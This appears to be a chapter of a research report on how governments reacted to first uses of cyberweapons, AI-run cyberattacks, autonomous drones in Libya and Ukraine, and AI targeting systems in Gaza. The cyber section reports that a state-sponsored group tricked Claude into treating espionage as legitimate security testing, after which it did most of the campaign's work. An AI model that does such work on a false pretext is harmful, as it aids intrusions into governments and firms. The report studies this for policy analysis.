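The opportunity that Renic described has also largely passed for autonomous weapons. They already cause casualties every day in the war in Ukraine, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. A treaty could still restrict them, but its supporters would have to persuade armies to give up weapons they are using.

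## Cyberattacks: from Stuxnet to attacks run by AI agents

Cyberattacks use computer code to steal information, disable computers or damage the machinery that computers control. Governments used them for years before agreeing on any rules, and the rules they agreed on in 2015 are voluntary. The best-known first use was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. The governments behind it have never officially acknowledged using it.

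### Stuxnet and the damage at Natanz

Stuxnet attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. The main account of its origins is Sanger (2012), *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article based on 18 months of interviews with anonymous officials. According to Sanger, the United States and Israel built the worm together. The programme began under President George W. Bush, and President Obama expanded it. American officials wanted to slow Iran's enrichment and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant.

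Before Stuxnet, Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, which *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the first on a national scale. Stuxnet was new because it caused physical destruction. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Sanger that earlier attacks had only affected other computers, and that with this one "somebody crossed the Rubicon."

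Sanger reports that the last attacks in the series temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running, a few weeks after the worm became public in the summer of 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, also estimated a loss of about 1,000 but dated it to late 2009 or early 2010. Its analysis appears in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case on the laws of war. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. The Obama administration thought the attacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this because enrichment soon recovered.

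Stuxnet was not supposed to leave Natanz, but a programming error let it get out on an engineer's computer and copy itself around the world. Obama worried that it might do damage elsewhere but let the attacks continue.

### A precedent nobody would claim

According to people who attended the meetings, Obama repeatedly worried that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, even carefully and in limited ways, it would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. The United States had a lot to lose from such attacks because its infrastructure depended on computers more than any other country's. Obama went ahead because he thought the alternative was an Israeli air strike and perhaps a regional war.

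In an interview reported in AFP's *Stuxnet was 'good idea': former CIA chief* (2012), Hayden called Stuxnet a "good idea" but said that other countries would conclude that someone had made such attacks legitimate. He also compared the moment to the atomic bombing of Japan, saying that "in one sense at least, it's August 1945", though he did not claim that the effects were similar.

The comparison with Hiroshima holds for the arrival of a new kind of weapon, but not for what followed. Truman announced the bombing the same day, and people soon learned what it had done. At Natanz, the attackers expected Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and at first the engineers were baffled. Iran's government later denied that the worm had hit its enrichment plants, then said it had found and contained it. There were no known deaths, and neither Iran nor the United States wanted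 to discuss the attack. The United States never had to explain why it considered the attack acceptable, so other governments had no official justification to accept or reject.

Secrecy also made Stuxnet less useful as a precedent. Another government could cite press reports, but no American statement of when such an attack was permissible. The attackers had aimed at one part of one plant, and a government that admitted the operation could have presented this narrow targeting as a rule for others to follow. Other governments learned that the method worked and that the attacker faced no obvious consequences. Hayden later complained that heavy classification prevented "a mature, public discussion" of these weapons, according to The New York Review of Books.

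Obama's silence probably did little to stop imitation. Iran announced its own military cyber unit in 2011, a year before Sanger's article. When the article appeared, The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?* warned that the loss of deniability could give Iran an internal justification for striking back. In August 2012 the Shamoon virus wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil producer. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) reports that it disabled about 35,000 machines, nearly three-quarters of the company's total. American officials suspected Iran. If they were right, Iran had followed the American example without citing it, though it might have developed such weapons anyway.

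### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to a cyberattack. A second attack a year later briefly blacked out part of Kyiv. Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. Like Stuxnet, NotPetya spread far beyond its apparent target, but it did much more harm to the other systems it reached.

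Britain, the United States and several allies publicly attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018, about eight months after the attack. The White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences. That wording condemned the way Russia had used a cyberweapon, whereas opponents of the atomic bomb had condemned the weapon itself, and it left room for more careful uses. The United States was widely believed to have carried out Stuxnet, so it could hardly have called all such weapons unacceptable.

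The penalties were slow and fairly light. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 on Russia's military intelligence service and some of its officers. In July 2020 the European Union used its cyber sanctions for the first time, against targets that included the Russian unit it held responsible for NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers that October, nearly five years after the first blackout. These steps showed that governments can identify attackers given enough time. But by then most of the public anger had passed, and officers who stayed in Russia had little reason to fear a trial.

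### Eleven voluntary norms

Russia proposed a binding treaty on cybersecurity in the late 1990s. The United States and its allies preferred to apply existing law and add voluntary norms. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven such norms. Under these norms, a government should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack that country's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its own territory for unlawful cyberattacks.

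The UN General Assembly called on all countries to follow the norms on 23 December 2015, the day a cyberattack cut power in western Ukraine. The norm on infrastructure covers only actions that are "contrary to" a country's obligations under international law, and governments disagree about what those obligations are. UN members nevertheless reaffirmed all eleven norms in 2021, according to a conference report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (Interface, 2025) finds that such frameworks often lack the clarity, practical guidance and enforcement they need. Ideas of responsible conduct also differ by region (Hurel, *Responsible Cyber Behaviour*, 2025), so governments that endorse the same text may expect different things from it.

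In *The Evolution of Cyber War* (2015), the political scientist Brian Mazanec compared how norms developed for chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons, and concluded that strong limits on cyberwarfare would develop slowly, if at all. Norms on a new weapon spread more easily when powerful countries see them as serving their own interests, and the United States, Russia and China all expected to gain from cyberweapons. Secrecy was another obstacle, because governments could not easily tell whether others were complying.

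Finnemore and Hollis see cyber norms as continuing processes. They object to the common view that a norm is a finished product that governments can agree on and announce. In their account, it matters who takes part, where they meet and how they get others to accept a norm, whether by incentives, persuasion or social pressure. A norm's meaning also shifts as people apply it to new cases. Finnemore and Hollis also doubt that computing is too fast, secret or hard to govern for lessons from other fields to apply.

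The two positions are fairly close, because Finnemore and Hollis do not promise success and allow that failure "may even be the dominant outcome". Mazanec's view fits the conduct of the major powers better, since the attacks on Ukraine and NotPetya came soon after he wrote. But the process view explains why the norms of 2015 did not disappear once Russia had apparently broken them. Governments kept returning to them, and critics could cite them as a standard.

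In September 2015 the United States and China made a narrower agreement not to steal commercial secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking it. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, so each side had to judge the purpose of a theft as well as who was behind it.

### Why most cyberattacks stay below the level of armed attack

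The UN Charter allows a country to defend itself by force if it suffers an armed attack, a threshold that most uses of force do not reach. Most governments do not think any cyberattack has clearly crossed it. Stuxnet came close, and the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study with NATO funding, records that the lawyers involved disagreed about whether the damage at Natanz was serious enough.

Fear of the response is part of the explanation, since attackers who want to avoid a war have good reason to stay below the threshold at which their victim would be allowed to use force. Raieste and colleagues, several of whom are Estonian officials, describe campaigns in which the attacker keeps each step just deniable enough that the victim responds slowly and without its allies. On this view, weak attribution encourages small attacks but discourages large ones, because a very destructive attack would give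 the victim's allies more reason to find out who did it.

Cyberattacks are also less useful in open war than early predictions suggested. Stuxnet took years of work and a replica of part of the Iranian plant, and Iran replaced the broken machines. The first Ukrainian blackout caused by a cyberattack lasted only hours. When Russia set out to destroy Ukraine's electricity supply in October 2022, it relied mainly on missiles and drones, which do more lasting damage.

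There is much less evidence of a moral prohibition. Obama worried about consequences and precedents, as T. V. Paul expects leaders to do with nuclear weapons, but Sanger does not describe anyone in the room treating a cyberattack as unthinkable. One former intelligence official told Sanger that the government had considered many more attacks than it carried out. That is evidence of caution, but not of what worried the officials. Governments do seem to limit how much damage a cyberattack does, and much less how it is done, which affects how they have reacted to AI.

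### The first reported campaign run mostly by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that plans a task, uses other software to carry out the steps, checks the results and decides what to do next. Stuxnet had some of this independence before modern AI, because it had to work inside a plant that was cut off from the internet. But it followed instructions that people had written in advance for one target, while an agent can adapt to networks it has not seen before.

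Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first public account of an AI agent doing most of the work in a large spying campaign. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude, tricking it into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the operation without human guidance (Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*). The targets included government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers got into a small number of them (Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*).

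The case is a first use in only a limited sense. It was espionage and destroyed nothing. Governments condemn espionage when they are the victims, but international law does not clearly prohibit it. People chose the targets, so "80 to 90 per cent" is a measure of the labour and gives little indication of who made the important decisions. The accusation came from a company, so it carries less diplomatic weight than a joint statement by governments like the one on NotPetya.

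Other state-backed groups were experimenting with AI at about the same time. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Google's findings that a Russian group had used an AI tool against Ukrainian targets, and that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea had misused Google's own model, Gemini. Because several countries tried the method within months of each other, a reaction to the first case had little time to discourage the next.

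### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models were months away from being able to launch attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses (Regan 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). ARTEX, a free tool that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, was released the following month. Its makers presented it as a way for organisations to test their own defences, but attackers were using it within weeks.

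On 22 October the European Commission detected signs of an attack that reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave and medical reimbursement systems for more than ten days. It confirmed the attack a month later, calling it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", but named no culprit (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). It was the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported (AP, 2026, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*).

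Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the rise to attack software that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that basic security would prevent nearly all of them. The agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people, but easy to detect, at least for now.

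On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the warning named no attackers and announced no arrests. Another US agency said that week it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

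These warnings do not show how many of the attacks came from governments. The FBI had said in November that both criminals and state-sponsored groups used ARTEX, and because anyone can download it, its use in an attack does little to identify the attacker. The tool kept spreading after the code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels online, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of those belonged to researchers and security testers, but the figures still suggest that a ban on possessing such tools would be hard to enforce.

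### Whether governments treated AI as a line

Governments mostly responded with security advice. The European Commission took services offline and warned the people affected, while the NCSC and the FBI told organisations how to protect themselves. None of the three said in these statements that using AI made an intrusion worse than the same intrusion by human hackers. No government appears to have called the use of AI in a cyberattack a violation in itself, although officials may have objected in private.

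The most forceful government action restricted who could use the most capable models. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control order in June 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, which in practice disabled them for everyone. Lawfare reports that access returned on 1 July. The order treated a powerful model as something to keep from rivals, but did not suggest that the United States would be wrong to use one.

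In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the United States promised to adopt AI agents for network "defense and disruption" (Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*). Australia is also investing in autonomous cyber capabilities, although the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* acknowledges that the law is uncertain in places. Governments with such plans are unlikely to condemn AI cyberattacks by others, and this reluctance may do as much to normalize them as the attacks themselves.

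There is a reasonable legal argument for treating human and AI attackers alike. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law increasingly judges cyber operations by their effects and by what a government could have foreseen, so a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software. Under that approach, an AI agent that shut down a hospital would break the same rules as a human hacker. But *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* says existing norms also assume that a person intended each action. These norms offer little guidance on an agent that goes further than its operators wanted, or on two automated systems that escalate a conflict before anyone intervenes.

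A rule against AI-run attacks would also be hard to apply, because victims usually cannot tell how much of an intrusion a person directed. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work in 2025 because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have had records of what the model did.

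## Weapons that choose their own targets: Libya and Ukraine

The first use of an autonomous weapon in war could date from 1943, 2020, 2024 or 2026, depending on which weapons count and which reports are true.

### Homing torpedoes and air defence

In 1943 the United States began using the Mark 24 Fido torpedo against German submarines. It used microphones to steer towards the sound of its target. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, counts it as an early weapon that could find and attack targets automatically. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. The broadest definitions of autonomous weapons also include landmines.

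Air-defence systems have also had automatic functions for decades. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, argue that these systems lowered the working standard of human control long before UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Operators often have only a short time to veto an attack. To exercise real control, they would need to understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation and be able to question the system's output. Bode and colleagues find that air-defence operators do not meet these conditions. Armed forces established this lower standard through how they designed and used the equipment, without any government announcing it.

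Engineers also decide how much error is acceptable when they define a target by features such as its weight, sound or radar signature. A broader definition misses fewer real targets but includes more things that nobody meant to attack.

The argument is convincing for air defence, but it may not extend to software that looks for people, because the older weapons mostly attack machines. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn notes that a child does not carry a powerful radar, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. A government could therefore accept automatic fire against missiles and still object to weapons that target people. But because many armed forces already rely on automatic air defence, a simple rule of "no autonomous weapons" would be much harder to agree on than "no gas."

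### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government launched an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's troops. Turkey supplied the government with weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually or let it steer itself using machine vision.

A year after the fighting, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the relevant paragraphs.

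This does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked a person. Because of the word "or", the Panel's wording does not specify which weapon hit which target. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one, and "remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved. The Panel also did not attribute any particular death to the Kargu-2. Its phrase "significant casualties" describes the Pantsir air-defence systems that Haftar's forces lost, though the technology site The Verge read it as referring to the forces themselves. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

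The Panel's main concern was the arms embargo. In its table of violations, it listed the Kargu-2 as a "loitering munition", meaning a weapon that waits over an area for a target, and held Turkey responsible for supplying it. Supplying it would have violated the embargo even if a person had controlled every strike.

Bode and colleagues quote the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, as saying that the drone used autonomy mainly for navigation and could not choose or attack anything without an operator's command. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also covered the denial. But STM had advertised software on the drone that could respond to vehicles and people, and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites the company as saying that the Kargu selects and engages targets using machine learning. STM had a commercial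 reason to make the drone sound advanced and, after the UN report, a political reason to make it sound less advanced, so neither its advertising nor its denial settles what happened in Libya.

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, but the headlines came in late May. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and that this would be the first known case "if confirmed". In June, the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone. But Bode and colleagues note that many accounts still present the incident as the first battlefield use of an autonomous weapon.

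An attack that nobody can verify makes a poor precedent. After Stuxnet, the broken centrifuges showed that an attack had taken place, even though no government admitted to it. In Libya, nobody could establish whether a Kargu-2 drone had chosen its own targets, so it was unclear what there was to condemn or defend. Physical evidence might not have helped much, because according to Kallenborn, a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

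Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that disputed claims about autonomous weapons can affect military doctrine, purchases and diplomacy before anyone has established the facts. A military that believes its rivals already have these weapons has a reason to build its own, even if the belief is false. The headlines about Libya helped campaigners make the danger seem real, but they also encouraged the idea that it was too late to stop such weapons.

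### How software takes over a drone's final approach

Many attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link to send commands and receive the video. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies, and the drone often loses its link just as it nears the target.

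To solve this problem, engineers attach a small module to the drone. According to *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, the module may consist of a camera and a chip. The pilot flies towards the target as usual, and software helps to recognise objects in the video. While the link still works, the pilot locks onto one of them. The software then follows that object in the video and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can finish the attack even if a jammer then cuts the link.

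CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written by Kateryna Bondar from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, covers developments up to early 2025. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Soldiers often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. They could learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. The range at which software could recognise a target grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

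A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, but must do so while the radio link works. If the enemy jams a wider area, the drone may lose its link before the pilot can see anything to lock onto. One response is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that both sides adopted such cables and that countermeasures were already in development. The other response is to let the software search for a target after the link is lost.

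The second change may need little new hardware, since the drone already has a camera and a chip that can recognise targets. Engineers could bring it about just by continuing to solve the problem of jamming, without anyone deciding in principle that machines should choose whom to kill. The pilot's role can shrink even before then. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, one user of the software told Мартищенко that it can mark a target a kilometre away that the user may not even be able to see. A person who approves such a target is relying on the software to have identified it correctly.

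### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine, 2024–2026

AI guidance was rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with it, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. That would have meant about a million drones, but the estimate doesn't show how many were delivered.

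Most drones with AI guidance do not choose their own targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes the technology as "task-level autonomy", which covers jobs such as tracking a target and guiding the final approach. Transformer's description of autonomous weapons causing daily casualties in Ukraine is plausible only if the term includes drones whose targets a person picked. Reports of "unmanned" operations can mislead in the same way. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

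The earliest claimed exception is a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any human decision. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones killed two Russian soldiers and that the test was a one-off.

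The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making drones sound effective. But he was speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, so officials do not seem to have been determined to suppress the claim. If the claim is true, the public could not react until two years after the test, when both armies had already moved on to newer systems.

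In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck targets deep inside Russia. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law, told Fleming that the drones used machine learning to select and hit targets according to instructions people had programmed in advance. In March 2026, soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), these drones can recognise a target, lock onto it and attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

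The best-documented autonomous attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The victims were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. The weapon was a Russian Molniya drone, one of about six flying together without transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each.

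The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones, but they could have been flying to fixed coordinates. The software is stronger evidence that a drone selected its own target. Russia had not encrypted it, so the Ukrainian experts could read the code and see what kinds of target it was meant to recognise. They concluded that an operator had chosen the petrol station and that the drone was supposed to pick the final target there, such as a propane tank.

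This is much better evidence than anyone produced for Libya, although it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. It is also unclear how widely Russia was using the system. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May, but three days before the strike, Костенко (2026) had reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that Russia was already using it there on a mass scale.

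Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

### What the governments say about human control

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that can select and attack targets without a person. Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that the goal was efficiency on the battlefield and "not about reaching 100% autonomy." LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) describes the centre's approach as keeping a "human in the loop."

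Other officials have been more eager to remove the human. The same month, Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently (Cyber Daily, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*, 2026). The government has also allowed companies to train AI for drones on real combat data. When it announced this, Fedorov said the future of war lay in autonomous systems (UNN, *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*).

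It is hard to tell how firmly Ukraine's rules bind its soldiers. *Line Crossed?* reports that the rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Bondar, writing a year earlier, found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force. The government may have tightened its rules since then, but the tests in Crimea suggest the rules allow experiments.

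Bondar told Nover that Ukraine keeps a person in the decision more for safety than for ethical reasons (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In one case, software mistook a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. Safety is a sensible reason, but it will weaken as the software improves. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons had the same problem, because it relied on bombs being inaccurate.

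Russia has opposed any binding rules on autonomous weapons, calling them premature and unnecessary. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on these weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Ukraine and 14 other countries abstained, although Ukraine has supported other resolutions on the role of people in the use of force.

After the Times investigation appeared in August 2026, analysts told reporters that Russia had crossed a dangerous threshold. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian commander who called the technology "a risk for the whole world". But Ukraine was testing its own version in Crimea, which made it hard to lead a campaign against the weapon itself. It could more easily condemn Russia for killing civilians, though that criticism leaves open whether an autonomous attack on soldiers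 would be acceptable.

### Self-defence, precision and civilians

Supporters of autonomous drones argue that Ukraine needs them to survive. Russia has many more soldiers, and Ukrainian officers told Bondar that their main technological goal was to get their own people out of direct combat. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, presents the issue as a conflict between survival and ethics.

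Existing law does not ban autonomous weapons as such. Bhuta explains that the ordinary rules on sparing civilians apply to them as to any other weapon. An autonomous attack on tanks far from any civilians could comply with those rules. Self-defence is a weaker argument for using them, because the right to fight back does not make every method lawful. The precedent would also be easy to abuse, since almost any government at war can claim to be defending itself.

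The argument from precision is more promising. If one drone can do the work of eight, fewer drones will crash or explode in the wrong place. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, set out the argument that critics should compare such weapons with human soldiers, whose conduct is "not always a very high standard". If machines complied with the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them.

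But Ukraine's improved hit rate shows only that more drones reach the object they are aimed at, not whether that object is a lawful target. Bondar also found that the drones were not especially precise, since Ukrainian forces expected them to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who spent time with Ukrainian drone units, argues that autonomy is weakening the protection of civilians. Illia, a Ukrainian soldier, said of AI guidance that "it locks onto a target regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not." Russian soldiers have used civilian cars and clothes to hide from drones, and Ukraine has changed its training so that pilots treat more ambiguous targets as threats. Illia argued that Ukraine should respond in kind when Russia breaks the rules. In the Second World War, both sides used the same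 reasoning to abandon the limits on submarine warfare and bombing.

Much of this would probably happen with human pilots too, since soldiers hide from any drone that can kill them. Autonomy adds danger because nobody may be watching when the situation changes. A pilot who sees a family get into a car can break off the attack, but nobody can call off a drone that has no radio link. Soldiers who spoke to AI Frontiers wanted limits for this reason. One drone commander said AI should only guide weapons to coordinates that people had set.

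The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are ambiguous evidence of the danger. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there, so it did not mistake the victims for a target. An operator watching the video might have avoided the building or called off the attack, but a person had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where any drone would have endangered civilians.

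The strike does show how far use of these weapons has spread. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. Five years later, Russia was using them in a city with no supervision after launch. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. Jamming makes this a serious risk because it gives both armies a reason to remove the operator even if neither wants to.

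Future attacks may also be harder to investigate. Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones so that Russia cannot copy it, and Russia could do the same. Investigators might then recover a drone with a camera, a chip and no antenna, but have no way to tell what it was programmed to target.

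## AI-generated targets in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. In the war that followed, Israel bombed Gaza much faster than in its earlier wars there, and its military used two software systems to help find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Both are decision-support systems, so officers approve the targets.

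Most public knowledge of how Israel used AI targeting systems in Gaza comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) described the Gospel and relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The sources were anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said.

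### From data to strike

Israel collects phone locations, call records, camera footage, payment data and information on family ties from across Gaza. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with two researchers who studied Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains how the software uses this data. Engineers give Lavender data on a small number of confirmed militants, and it searches for people with similar data. Computer scientists call this positive-unlabeled learning, because the program starts with confirmed examples of militants but none of civilians. Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

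A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists signs that such a program might use to identify militants. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also do these things, especially in a war.

An officer then approves the name. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? follows the person's phone and alerts the military when he enters a particular place, often his family's home. Officers pick a weapon and compare the number of civilians they expect to kill with the number allowed. A commander then approves the strike.

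People make decisions throughout this process, but they make some of the most important ones before an officer sees a name. They decide whom to count as a militant in the training data, where to set the threshold and how many civilian deaths to allow. Those decisions largely determine what will happen to the person named.

The Gospel combines data in a similar way, but it suggests places. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the military had sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza before. According to +972's sources, the military's targets in 2023 included the homes of junior militants. The sources said it also bombed "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, partly so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas.

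### What the officers reported and what the IDF denies

Abraham's sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent of the people had links to Hamas. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women.

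In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In its fullest account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike.

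The sources also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths. In the first weeks, officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and the limit fell to five for a time before rising again. The limit was far higher for senior commanders. One source said the military accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, in October 2023. Abraham quotes an American general who said the US campaign against Islamic State typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander. The IDF replies that it weighs military advantage against civilian harm separately for every strike and never by category.

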